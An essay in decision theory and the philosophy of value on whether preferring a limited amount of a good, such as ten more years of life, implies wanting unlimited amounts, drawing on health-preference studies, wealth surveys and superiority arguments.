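# Whether Preferring a Finite Good Shows a Preference for Unlimited Amounts of It

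## What a single choice establishes

Decision theory studies how a person's choices fit with her beliefs and values, and the theory of value studies what makes one outcome better than another. Both deal with goods that come in amounts, such as years of life, happy people or money, and researchers in both have to work out what a preference for a limited amount of a good implies about larger and unlimited amounts. Outside these fields, people often assume that someone who wants ten more years of life must want life in general, and so must want as much of it as she can get.

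Suppose Ruth, who is seventy, can either have ten more happy, healthy years or give her town a new library. She takes the ten years. The library is the rival, meaning the alternative against which Ruth compares an amount of the good. A friend hears about the choice and infers that Ruth would like to live forever and would give up nearly anything for more time.

Nagel (1986) reasons in a similar way in *The view from nowhere*. He imagines a choice between living for another week and dying in five minutes. He writes that he would always choose the week, and concludes "by a version of mathematical induction" that he would be glad to live forever. His starting point is much stronger than Ruth's, because "always" commits him on an unending series of choices, while Ruth has made only one.

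Health economists routinely ask the public to make choices like Ruth's. Their method, the time trade-off, asks a person to compare ten years in some state of ill health with a shorter time in full health. *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol* describes the usual procedure. The interviewer starts with ten years on each side, then changes the time in full health in half-year steps until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If a respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, the interviewer instead asks them to compare up to ten years of full health with ten years of full health followed by ten years in the state. Neither version offers more than ten years of full health, so the answers are at most indirect evidence about longer spans.

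### Preference, utility and expected utility

To prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this working definition, which makes every preference a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts preference on this ground with notions like "good" and "desired", which evaluate one thing by itself. Ruth's choice is evidence of a pairwise preference, which is a ranking of one option above another when she compares only those two. Her friend has gone from that to "Ruth wants life", which is a statement about life on its own.

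Strictly, a choice does not establish even that much. Some economists equate preferring with choosing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, a person may have to choose between options that she ranks as equal or cannot rank at all. To give the friend's inference its best chance, we can assume that Ruth's choice expresses a judgement she made with everything relevant in view, which philosophers call a total preference. A partial preference ranks options in only one respect. For example, Ruth might rank ninety years above eighty as far as length goes and still, all things considered, turn down the extra ten.

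A utility is a number that represents an option's place in someone's preferences. Ordinal utility, the least demanding kind, requires only that a preferred option get a higher number. Ruth's ten years and her library could be numbered 1 and 0.5, or 900 and 2. A calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why these numbers can't be used to evaluate gambles. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages only 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so the new numbers are just as legitimate, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

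Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how far apart options are. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She can choose Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until she does not mind which she gets. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has three chances in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. In this richer kind of utility, called cardinal utility, the numbers for the two end points are arbitrary, like those for the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but the traveller's preferences determine Bangkok's relative position between them.

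The method relies on expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when a person can be treated as ranking gambles by this sum. She must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she must rank C at least as high as A (transitivity). For any three options in order, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). Replacing one part of a lottery with something she likes at least as much must never make the lottery worse to her (independence). Anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if she were calculating expected utilities, and her utilities are fixed once the two end points of the scale are set.

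For Ruth, let getting no extra years have utility 0 and getting ten extra happy years have utility 1. If the library has utility 0.5, then to Ruth, the library for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of the ten years.

### Six claims in one inference

The friend's conclusion contains at least six claims. In the list below, "≻" means "is preferred to", and n, m, x and y are finite amounts.

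- (a) This amount beats this rival. Ten units ≻ R, where R is one particular thing, such as the library.
- (b) More is always better. For every amount n and every larger amount m, m units ≻ n units, other things equal.
- (c) Enough of the good outweighs any rival. For every rival R there is an amount n such that n units ≻ R.
- (d) A tiny chance of enough of the good beats any sure amount. For every amount x and every probability p above zero there is an amount y such that y units with probability p, and otherwise nothing, ≻ x units for certain.
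- (e) An endless supply beats every finite amount.
- (f) One should get as much of the good as possible, whatever else one has to give up.

Claim (a) mentions one amount and one rival. The next three claims begin with "for every", so one favourable instance does not prove them. The order of the phrases also matters. "For every rival there is an amount" lets the amount depend on the rival, so a stronger rival may need a larger n. "There is an amount that beats every rival" is a much bolder claim, because the same n must beat them all.

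Claim (b) is called monotonicity. Claim (c) is called the Archimedean condition, after the property of ordinary numbers that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, illustrate it with two holidays. You prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but it seems plausible that you would switch if enough days were added to the Copenhagen trip. Their definition uses "at least as good as" where (c) uses "preferred to". The difference disappears if more is always better, because adding one unit to an equally good option then makes it the preferred one.

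The usual names for (d) are recklessness and fanaticism. The wording above follows Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). Someone reckless about years of life would trade a guaranteed hundred years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite but immense span, and so would almost certainly die at once.

Claim (e) needs its own support because an endless supply is not one of the amounts that (a) to (d) cover. Claim (f), unlike the others, is about what to do. It is a recommendation to maximise whatever the competing considerations, and people who want a great deal of life regularly don't go that far. Bricker (1985), in *On Living Forever*, wants a life with no last year, and would even like more years after an infinite sequence of them, "but not at any cost". He wants them only if he keeps his wits and has a fair balance of pleasure over pain,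 the same conditions he puts on wanting to reach a hundred. Nagel would also welcome an endless life, but he does not hold (f) either, since he thinks death is acceptable when dying can prevent a greater evil.

A claim on the list need not imply the ones before it. For example, someone might value shoes only in pairs, with each additional pair adding the same value. Adding a single shoe to a complete set of pairs gives her nothing, so more is not always better for her, and (b) fails. But enough shoes will outweigh any rival with a finite utility, and even a tiny chance of enough shoes will beat any number she could have for certain, so she satisfies (c) and (d).

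### Five ways to value the same ten years

A value function gives the utility of each amount n of a good. Ruth might have any of the five below. Each gives 0 for no extra years and 1 for ten. Since the library is worth 0.5, all five are consistent with her choice of ten years over the library.

On the linear function, each year adds as much as the one before. On the logarithmic function, each year adds less than the one before, but the total still grows without limit ("ln" in the table is the natural logarithm). On the levelling function, the first ten years add 1 and each later decade adds half as much as the one before, so the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. On the capped function, more time after ten years is neither better nor worse. On the peaked function, ten years is the best amount, twenty is no better than none, and anything beyond twenty is worse than none. The capped and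 peaked functions are cases of satiation, in which a person does not prefer more beyond a certain amount.

| Function | Value of n units | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 | Amount needed to beat a rival worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n/10 | 1 | 2 | 100 | more than 30 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + n)/ln 11 | 1 | 1.27 | 2.88 | more than 1,330 |
| Levelling | 2(1 − 2^(−n/10)) | 1 | 1.5 | just under 2 | no amount |
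| Capped | the smaller of n/10 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no amount |
| Peaked | n(20 − n)/100 | 1 | 0 | −9,800 | no amount |

The functions agree completely at ten years. At a thousand years the highest value is 100 and the lowest is −9,800.

Ruth's choice of ten years over the library does not guarantee that she would also choose a larger amount of the same good over the library. The peaked function is consistent with her choice, but it gives eighteen years a value of 18 × 2/100, or 0.36, which is less than the library's 0.5. On that function, she would choose the library over eighteen years.

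The alternative could instead be saving the life of an old friend, which is worth 3 to Ruth on the same scale. This means that she finds ten years for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving him equally good. On the linear function, she would need more than 30 years before she preferred them to saving him. On the logarithmic function, she would need more than 1,330, because n years are worth more than 3 only when 1 + n exceeds 11 × 11 × 11, which is 1,331. On the levelling function, the value of the years never exceeds 2, so she saves her friend however many years she is offered. The same holds for the capped and peaked functions, whose highest value is 1.

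Under the levelling function, Ruth always prefers more years, yet there is something that no number of years can outweigh. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe how the contribution of each further unit can shrink towards zero in such a way that the total keeps rising but stays below a fixed limit. A good that stands above another in this way is called a superior good. Even always preferring more years does not establish that Ruth's preferences satisfy the Archimedean condition, so her single choice of ten years cannot establish it either.

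Gambles divide the functions in a similar way. Suppose Ruth can have either ten years for certain or an even chance of n years and otherwise none. She takes the gamble once n is above 20 on the linear function, and once n is above 120 on the logarithmic function. On the levelling function she refuses for any n, because the prize is worth less than 2 and half of it is worth less than 1. If the chance is only one in a thousand, she needs a prize of more than 10,000 years on the linear function and more than 11^1,000 − 1 years on the logarithmic function. The second number has 1,042 digits, which is absurdly large but finite, and recklessness requires only a finite prize. The capped and peaked functions never justify giving up ten sure years for a gamble, however good the odds.

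Beckstead and Thomas prove the general result behind these figures. A person who ranks gambles by their expected value is reckless exactly when the value of the good has no upper limit. If there is an upper limit, she is timid instead, meaning that sometimes no increase in the amount makes up for a very slight fall in its probability. They also warn against inferring an upper limit from risk aversion. A person is averse to risk if each additional unit adds less value than the last, but the total value can still grow without limit, as it does with a logarithmic function.

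A person can also meet the Archimedean condition without being reckless, because the condition depends on which rivals there are. Suppose that nothing Ruth could have in place of more years is worth more than 1.5 to her. On the levelling function, anything over twenty years then beats every rival, so (c) is true of her. But she is still as unwilling as before to stake ten sure years on an even chance of a longer life.

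The friend has two serious replies. First, he may point out that the extra years are happy by stipulation, and ask how a happy year could fail to improve a life, or could make it worse. This is a fair complaint against the peaked function, and perhaps against the capped one. But it relies on the stipulation rather than on Ruth's choice. Bricker openly argues this way, holding that the longer life is better as long as the added years are themselves worth living. He reaches this view by considering a life as a whole from the outside. His premise is independent of Ruth's choice, since someone could accept it without ever having chosen between ten years and a library, or choose as Ruth did and reject it.

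The friend may also ask why ten years should be good and the eleventh worthless. Without a reason for a cut-off, he may say, the simplest guess is that what holds for ten years holds for any number. This argument has some force against the capped function, which changes abruptly at an arbitrary point, but none against the levelling function, which follows one smooth formula throughout. A preference for simple rules might therefore support inferring (b) from Ruth's choice, though only as a reasonable guess about her. It cannot support inferring (c) or (d), because the levelling function is about as simple as the logarithmic one and satisfies neither.

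Even the most generous assumptions do not establish (f). If Ruth has the linear utility function, more years are always better for her, enough years outweigh any rival good with a finite utility, and a tiny chance of enough years beats any sure number of years. But if she must choose between twenty years, worth 2, and her friend's life, worth 3, she gives up the years to save her friend.

### Ranking amounts and measuring them

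If Ruth chooses only between amounts of life, such as twenty years or thirty, or thirty years or a thousand, without the library, the friend or the gambles, she always takes the larger amount on the linear, logarithmic and levelling functions. All three functions therefore rank amounts of life in the same order.

If v is the linear value of some amount, the levelling value of the same amount is 2(1 − 2^(−v)). This conversion preserves the order of the values, so it is a relabelling that ordinal utility permits. Ruth's ranking is therefore the same under both functions, even though the linear values increase without limit and the levelling values stay below 2.

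A utility function is bounded if no amount of the good has a utility above some finite ceiling, and unbounded if there is no such ceiling. So neither word describes a ranking of amounts alone. If Ruth tells her friend that she would always prefer a longer happy life to a shorter one, he learns a good deal about her ranking but not whether her utility function is bounded. As the table shows, she could prefer every longer life to every shorter one even if her utility never rose above a finite ceiling.

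He also needs information about how much better one amount is than another. Beckstead and Thomas similarly say that the idea of an upper limit on value makes sense only if there are facts about how much better outcomes are, as well as facts about which are better. Philosophers disagree about where facts about how much better outcomes are come from. Some think they exist independently and that expected value theory is then applied to them. Others, including John Broome, think the question "how much better?" is ambiguous at best until preferences over gambles give it a meaning.

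The disagreement affects how to interpret a bounded utility function. Ruth might think that every happy year is exactly as good as the last, and still turn down all long-odds gambles because she dislikes risk so much. In the standard theory, her utility is then bounded, even though she thinks the total goodness of the years is not. An observer who saw only her choices among gambles could not tell her apart from someone who thinks that later years add less and less.

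Ranking rival goods provides part of the missing information without any measuring. If Ruth ranks her friend's life in the same list as the various amounts of life, the list will show whether she prefers some number of years to her friend's life. The figure of 3 could come only from a gamble between the friend's life and something else.

Applied researchers also have to take a position on this issue, and often do so without saying so. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used time trade-off interviews to value life with a severe skin disease. Interviewers found how many years in full health each respondent considered as good as ten years in a given state of health, and the researchers divided that number by ten to get a utility between 0 and 1. An answer of five years gives 0.5, which is the value of the linear function at n = 5. The levelling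 function gives 0.59 for the same five years and the logarithmic function gives 0.75. The respondent's answer is equally consistent with all three functions.

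## Whether more is always better

Claim (b), monotonicity, fails on both the capped and the peaked functions. After ten years, Ruth is indifferent to more on the capped function and would rather not have more on the peaked one. Surveys often don't distinguish these attitudes, because someone who doesn't care whether she gets more may give the same answer as someone who would refuse it.

### What economists assume

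Much of economic theory needs only a weaker condition, called local non-satiation. It concerns bundles, which are lists of amounts of different goods, such as three loaves and two litres of milk. A person's preferences are locally non-satiated if, for every bundle x and every distance ε above zero, however small, there is a bundle y such that

|y − x| < ε and y ≻ x.

In other words, some small change would always make her better off, but the condition doesn't specify which. If Ruth has the peaked function and fifteen years ahead of her, she would prefer a slightly shorter life, so the condition holds at fifteen years even though she wants less. It fails only at ten, where every small change would make her worse off.

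Suppose that Ruth also cares about money and always wants a little more. The condition now holds even at ten years, because ten years with a little more money is better than ten years without it. So a person can meet the economists' condition and still have had enough of nearly everything. Economists value the condition largely because a consumer who meets it spends her whole budget, whichever goods she has had enough of.

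Introductory textbooks make a bolder claim. The social psychologist Paul Bain collects examples in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a guest post highly critical of economics. He quotes Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, who explain scarcity by people's "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". Even this is a claim about goods taken together. If it is true of Ruth, she always still wants something, but not necessarily more years.

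Money is a special case because it can buy many other things. Someone who has had enough coffee and enough holidays can spend the next thousand pounds on something else. If there is any good of which more is always better, we should expect it to be money.

### Why people stop wanting more

Some goods stop being useful once a want is met. A thirsty person enjoys the first glass of water and perhaps the third, but the tenth does nothing for her. Other goods need something else alongside them. A hundred tickets for tonight's concert are little use to someone with two friends to bring. And some goods change character as they accumulate. A person who loves having six guests for dinner may dread having sixty, because sixty make a crowd. Illness can also change in character as it continues. Someone may get through a month of severe pain by looking forward to its end, but she cannot do that in the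 same way if the pain will last twenty years.

The friend can reply that in some of these cases other things are not equal. Suppose Ruth turns down an extra hundred years because everyone she loves would be dead. He can say that she is refusing bereavement rather than years. To check, we can remove the side effect and ask her again. If Ruth would accept the hundred years provided her family and friends had them too, she had not reached satiation with life. Bricker's conditions on his own wish for more years also set side effects aside.

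This reply is reasonable, but the friend can overuse it. If he counts every reason for refusing more as a side effect, (b) is compatible with anything Ruth might choose and so predicts nothing about her choices. It seems best to count something as a side effect only if the same amount of the good could come without it. By this test bereavement is a side effect, but having already quenched one's thirst is not, since nobody can drink a tenth glass in a row and still be as thirsty as before the first. Boredom in a very long life is harder to classify, and Bernard Williams's argument about the tedium of endless life depends on how we classify it.

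### Throwing the surplus away

Economists also defend monotonicity by appealing to free disposal. Suppose Ruth has twenty tins of soup and wants only ten. If she can throw the other ten away at no cost, twenty tins can't be worse for her than ten.

For goods that people can discard, this is a good argument against the peaked function. It doesn't count against the capped function, because it shows only that the larger amount is at least as good, and (b) requires it to be better. The argument also assumes that disposal is free. Someone who knows she will eat whatever chocolate is in the house may sensibly prefer the small box.

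Unwanted years of illness can't be thrown away like surplus tins of soup. A person who is going to live for twenty years with constant migraines can avoid the last ten only by ending her life, which brings harms of its own. The choices that researchers offer also stipulate that she lives out the whole period. Happy people are another good without free disposal. Experiments on poor health therefore test (b) more severely than experiments with money or soup would.

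### How long people would live in poor health

Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, asked health professionals to imagine spending a specified time in a specified state of health. They measured preferences with a questionnaire and a technique based on certainty equivalents (sure outcomes that a person finds as good as a gamble). The longer the time or the worse the state, the more professionals preferred to die immediately. Sutherland and colleagues concluded that people have a "maximal endurable time" for a given state, beyond which their attitude to further time changes dramatically.

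Comparisons with immediate death locate this time only roughly. On the peaked function, Ruth prefers any period under twenty years to none at all, but past ten years she would rather have less. A researcher who asked only whether she would prefer immediate death to a given period would put the turning point at twenty years. He would have to ask her to choose between two different periods in the same state to find that it is ten.

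Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, asked university and high-school students in the Netherlands to choose between a shorter and a longer life with an illness. Some chose between living 25 years and living 50 years with breast cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Others chose between living 10 years and living 20 years with migraine on about five days a week. In the first cancer experiment, the interviewers stressed that the pain and discomfort would stay constant and that either life would end with a painless death in an accident. Otherwise a student might have thought that someone who survives for 50 years must feel better during the first 25.

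Across four experiments, 103 of the 176 students preferred the shorter life. This figure is weak evidence of how common the preference is, because Stalmeier and colleagues were looking for health states that would produce it. Before their first migraine experiment, they varied the number of days with migraine until twelve of the 28 students in the class preferred the shorter period, and then made the condition slightly worse. Still, an ordinary condition, frequent migraine, was enough to produce the preference.

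Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, covered a much wider range of states. They recruited 90 economics undergraduates in Murcia, Spain, and described seven health states with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that grades problems such as pain and immobility. The mildest state involved only moderate anxiety or depression. In the worst, the person was confined to bed with extreme pain and anxiety. Each state could last 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 years. Each student ranked the five durations in one session. In two other sessions, each a week apart, the student chose between them in pairs, making seventy choices in all.

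These answers bear directly on the friend's inference because one of the durations was zero. A student who prefers 13 years in some state to none, and also prefers 13 years to 57, has chosen a finite amount of a good over an alternative and then declined a larger amount of it. Of the 90 students, 43 showed a maximal endurable time of this kind for at least one state in the pairwise choices, and 64 did in the rankings. Only six students in the choices, and one in the rankings, preferred more years to fewer in every state.

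The pattern was most common for states of intermediate severity. For a state with extreme pain in which the person can walk but can't wash or dress, 42.7 per cent of the students had a peak in their choices and 49.4 per cent in their rankings. The figures for the worst state were 19.1 and 14.9 per cent, because most students wanted as little of it as possible. The students' favourite duration was shorter for more severe states.

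Some of the answers may be forced guesses, because Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues did not let the students call two durations equally good, but guessing would have produced a different pattern. Five durations can be ranked in 120 orders, and only 16 of these have a single peak or run steadily in one direction. A student who ranked at random would therefore produce some other order about 87 per cent of the time, yet only three of the 90 students did so for any state. A more serious worry is that each session began with practice tasks that allowed students to prefer fewer years, which may have suggested the idea to some of them. The students were also about twenty years old and may have found 57 years of illness hard to imagine. Leaving out the 57-year option made peaks less frequent but did not eliminate them.

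Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed an older and more varied group of 21 Australian adults while they made such choices. Almost half preferred some very poor health state to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. They spoke of being able to "soldier on" for a while. Those who gave a best duration chose times ranging from three months to two years.

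Part of the pattern may also have another explanation, because many participants said in the interviews that they wanted a few weeks to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or hand over their computer passwords. Suppose that avoiding death today is worth 5 to someone for these reasons, and that each month in the poor state is worth −1. Two months are then worth 3 and ten months are worth −5. She chooses two months over immediate death and two months over ten, as someone with a maximal endurable time would, even though she never valued time in that state. To separate the two explanations, Peasgood and colleagues also offered a week of good health as the alternative to the poor state, since a week leaves time for goodbyes.

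One thoughtful participant preferred three years in the worst possible state to immediate death, but then preferred immediate death to six months in a less severe state. The participant was thinking about family in the first case and about the quickness of a heart attack in the second. Answers like these make it hard to say how much life the person "really" wants.

### When people contradict their own choices

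The Dutch students contradicted themselves more systematically. They chose between two periods of illness and also answered time trade-off questions, stating how many healthy years would be as good as each period. Suppose a student prefers 25 years with cancer to 50, but says that the 25 years are as good as 14 healthy years and the 50 years are as good as 27. Presumably she would rather have 27 healthy years than 14, so her trade-off answers imply that 50 years with cancer are better than 25, the opposite of her choice. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

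| Participants | State and periods compared | Number asked | Preferred the shorter life | Of these, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students | Breast cancer, 25 or 50 years | 48 | 33 | 23 |
| High-school students | Breast cancer, 25 or 50 years | 39 | 17 | 14 |
| High-school students | Migraine 4.5 days a week, 10 or 20 years | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| High-school students | Migraine 5 days a week, 10 or 20 years | 61 | 37 | 27 |
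| All | | 176 | 103 | 79 |

The friend could argue that perhaps the preference for a shorter life was a slip, and the trade-off answers show that most of these students wanted more years. If so, only the 24 students who did not reverse are evidence against (b).

Stalmeier and colleagues tested something close to this in their last experiment. They explained the inconsistency on a blackboard and asked the 27 students who had shown it whether they wanted to change any of their answers. On average, the students rated their understanding of the problem at 7.5 out of 10. Twenty-one changed nothing. The other six changed their figures for healthy years, which made four of them consistent. None of the 27 gave up the preference for the shorter life.

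The twenty-one who left the form alone are weak evidence of firm conviction, because doing so was the easiest option. The six who corrected it are more informative because they all corrected the same side of the contradiction, but six is a small number.

The trade-off answers also seem to come from a rule of thumb. In the cancer experiments, participants who reversed equated 25 years with cancer to an average of 13.9 healthy years, and 50 years with cancer to 27.2, about 55 per cent in both cases. When interviewers asked about these figures, some participants replied, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?" A person who always names 55 per cent of the period she is given will name a larger number for a longer period, whether or not she wants the longer period.

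*Proportional Heuristics in Time Tradeoff and Conjoint Measurement* (Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Unic, 1996), an earlier paper apparently on the same cancer participants, reports separate figures for the 13 people who preferred the shorter life and did not reverse. These figures show what answers look like without the rule. Converted into years, they are about 1.4 healthy years for 5 years with cancer, 2.4 for 10, 3.5 for 25 and 2.1 for 50, so they rise and then fall, as the peaked function does. The people who preferred 50 years to 25 gave nearly constant proportions, like those who reversed, with answers between 72 and 75 per cent for every period from ten years up. A researcher with only the trade-off answers could not have distinguished someone who wanted more years from someone who had reversed.

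People do sometimes make mistakes about more and less. Many put a higher price on a 95 per cent chance of $96 and otherwise nothing than on a 95 per cent chance of $96 and otherwise $24, even though the second gamble is plainly better. According to Stalmeier and colleagues, when the psychologists who studied this effect pointed out the inconsistency, most participants changed their answers and the effect disappeared. The preference for a shorter life with migraine persisted when participants were challenged in the same way.

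I take the choices, then, to be better evidence than the trade-offs.

Both sets of answers may instead be genuine. In that case the students' preferences are intransitive, so no value function describes them, whether it rises forever or has a peak.

The conflict persists when gambles replace healthy years. In a test with 59 respondents, 48 preferred ten years with migraine to twenty, and 34 of those 48 then gave answers about gambles that implied the opposite. Reversals also occur when respondents don't have to name a number. In Murcia, between 1.5 and 33 per cent of answers, depending on the state of health, switched between the rankings and the pairwise choices. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suggest that people more easily notice how duration and illness interact when they see all the durations side by side, which would explain why peaks were more common in the rankings. The share of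 people with a maximal endurable time therefore depends a good deal on the method used, although the pattern appeared with both.

These results undermine a natural source of support for (b). Time trade-off studies usually assume that if a state is better than death, more time in it is better still. Respondents' answers tend to fit that assumption, but they would fit it even if many respondents wanted less time.

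But Ruth's extra years are happy ones, and the friend still has a decent case about those. The closest comparison in Murcia is the state with moderate anxiety or depression and no other problem. Only 1.1 per cent of the students had a peak for that state in their choices, and 10.3 per cent in their rankings. So when life is fairly good, nearly everyone seems to want more of it, at least up to another 57 years.

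### Asking people how much they would like

In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) report two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants. They asked people for their ideal lifespan and their ideal levels of goods such as happiness, freedom, health and intelligence. The median ideal lifespan was about 90 years, and it rose to about 120 when participants imagined a pill that would keep them young.

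The pill lets participants answer the question again with a side effect removed, as the friend asked earlier. Frailty evidently accounts for some of people's reluctance to live longer, but most participants still named a modest limit. They may have been thinking of other consequences that the pill wouldn't prevent, such as outliving their friends or crowding the planet.

The lifespan someone considers ideal may also differ from what she would choose when the time came. Someone who says at forty that she would ideally live to 120 might well ask for another year if she were 120 and in good health. Nagel expects that he would always choose to live another week. His prediction and her ideal can both be accurate, because he is predicting a series of choices he would make as his life went on, while she is describing a whole life in advance.

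For goods like happiness, the participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, which also makes their answers hard to interpret. A person who picks 100 cannot ask for more, so she might want an unlimited amount or exactly that much. A person who picks 80 may think that perfect happiness is impossible, or may just dislike the ends of scales.

Money avoids some of these problems because it comes in definite amounts. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose among lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. All the lotteries had the same odds, so choosing a larger prize did not reduce the chance of winning.

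In 86 per cent of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8 to 39 per cent. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Bain and Bongiorno found no link between a country's economic development and how many of its people had unlimited wants.

The label "unlimited" is too strong for the people who chose $100 billion. That was the largest prize on a finite list, and someone who wanted no more than $200 billion would have chosen it too. The choice also does not show whether these people's utility for money is bounded, because they were only ranking amounts.

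The smaller choices can also be explained in several ways. Bain describes the question as how much money people would need to achieve their ideal life. A person whose ideal life costs $10 million could answer $10 million and still be pleased to receive $20 million. Someone with a capped function might choose $10 million because she is indifferent to anything above it. A person who wants more money may still not want to be the richest person alive, because of the publicity, danger and requests for money. Free disposal would not help her much, because it is hard to give away $99 billion without attracting attention.

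The prizes were also imaginary. Stalmeier and colleagues note that experiments with gambles have generally found little difference between imaginary and real payments, but those experiments used much smaller sums. The survey is still a problem for the view that people obviously always want more money. Most participants could have had a larger prize at the same odds and did not ask for it. To keep (b), the friend has to explain their answers by the wording or by side effects, and he would need evidence for that explanation.

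According to Bain, economists responded to the survey by citing work by Richard Easterlin. Easterlin had used an American study, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car, travel and a vacation home, they wanted and which they already had. He concluded that people's wants grow in step with their incomes, so that on average they always want about two more of the goods than they own.

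Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the data Easterlin used. They argue that he relied on selected subsets, and they used the full sample of 11,865 people. About a third reported no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes reported fewer on average.

Reviewers objected that ten goods can't include everything a person might want. The objection is sound, and it especially damages the result about income, because a rich person who owns all ten goods counts as having no unfulfilled wants even if she wants things that aren't on the list. Bain replies that Easterlin's list had the same fault and nobody criticized him for it. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it leaves both sides without a test of whether wants run out. Bain also reports that a journal editor who rejected the paper said very few economists believe in literal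 non-satiation anyway. If the editor is right, textbooks present as a universal truth what economists treat as a convenient approximation.

The same American study also included broader questions, which avoid the limits of the list. Only about half of the respondents said that they wanted a lot of money, or a job that pays much more than average, and the proportion grew between the 1970s and the 1990s. But people who do not aspire to wealth may still prefer a slightly larger income to a smaller one. They would count against (b) only if they were offered a pay rise with no extra work or other conditions and did not want it.

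## Whether enough of a good outweighs any rival

Suppose Ruth agrees with her friend about (b) and always prefers a longer happy life to a shorter one. She can still reject (c), the Archimedean condition, as the levelling function showed. But a coherent formula can describe preferences that nobody has, or that nobody should have. Philosophers have looked for real examples mainly by comparing a little of something excellent with a lot of something mediocre.

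### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define superiority for objects of any kind, such as days, pleasures or whole lives. They assume that the ranking of these objects is complete and transitive, and that more of each object is better than less. The Archimedean condition, that enough of one good outweighs any other, can then fail to two degrees:

- A is strongly superior to B if a single A is better than any number of Bs.
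- A is weakly superior to B if some number of As is better than any number of Bs.

W. D. Ross thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals even a little virtue. James Griffin made a weaker claim. He found it plausible that fifty years of life at a very high level, with close relationships and real accomplishments, are better than any number of years with barely enough simple pleasure to make them worth living, but he did not say the same of a single excellent day.

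Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a small model to show how both relations can arise from finite values. Suppose Ruth values one concert at 5, one film at 3 and one crossword at 2, and each further item of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before.

| | One | Two | Three | Ceiling, never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Films | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Crosswords | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

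Every crossword makes Ruth better off, but any number of them together is worth less than 4 to her, so she prefers a single concert. Concerts are therefore strongly superior to crosswords. They are only weakly superior to films, because she prefers two concerts to any number of films but prefers three films to one concert. Films are also weakly superior to crosswords, because she prefers enough films to any number of crosswords but prefers enough crosswords to one film.

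One good can be weakly superior to another even if a single unit of it is worth less than a single unit of the other. Suppose Ruth also likes walks, and each walk is worth 1 however many she takes. She prefers one concert to one walk, but she prefers eleven walks to any number of concerts. Walks are therefore weakly superior to concerts.

### A short rich life and a long dull one

In 1927 the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, explains that McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, however much knowledge, virtue and love the human life contained. If an hour of human life is worth a million oyster hours, the oyster-like life becomes more valuable than a ninety-year human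 life after ninety million years.

Roger Crisp later gave a more vivid version of the comparison, in which you are a soul waiting to be born and must choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which has only the mildest pleasure but can last as long as you like. Most people choose Haydn. They may accept that a longer oyster life is better for the oyster than a shorter one, and that a day of mild pleasure is better than nothing, but they deny that enough such days would be better than Haydn's life.

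Kraut considers several defenses of this refusal. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting from day to day, so it has one good now and another later but never accumulates them. This may be right about oysters, but it makes the case a poor test of the Archimedean condition, because the defense relies on a peculiarity of the oyster's mind.

Other defences resemble the functions in Ruth's table. The oyster's pleasure might stop being good for it after a certain time, as on the capped function. Or each day might add some good, but in amounts that shrink towards zero, as on the levelling function. Only the second defence is consistent with always preferring more.

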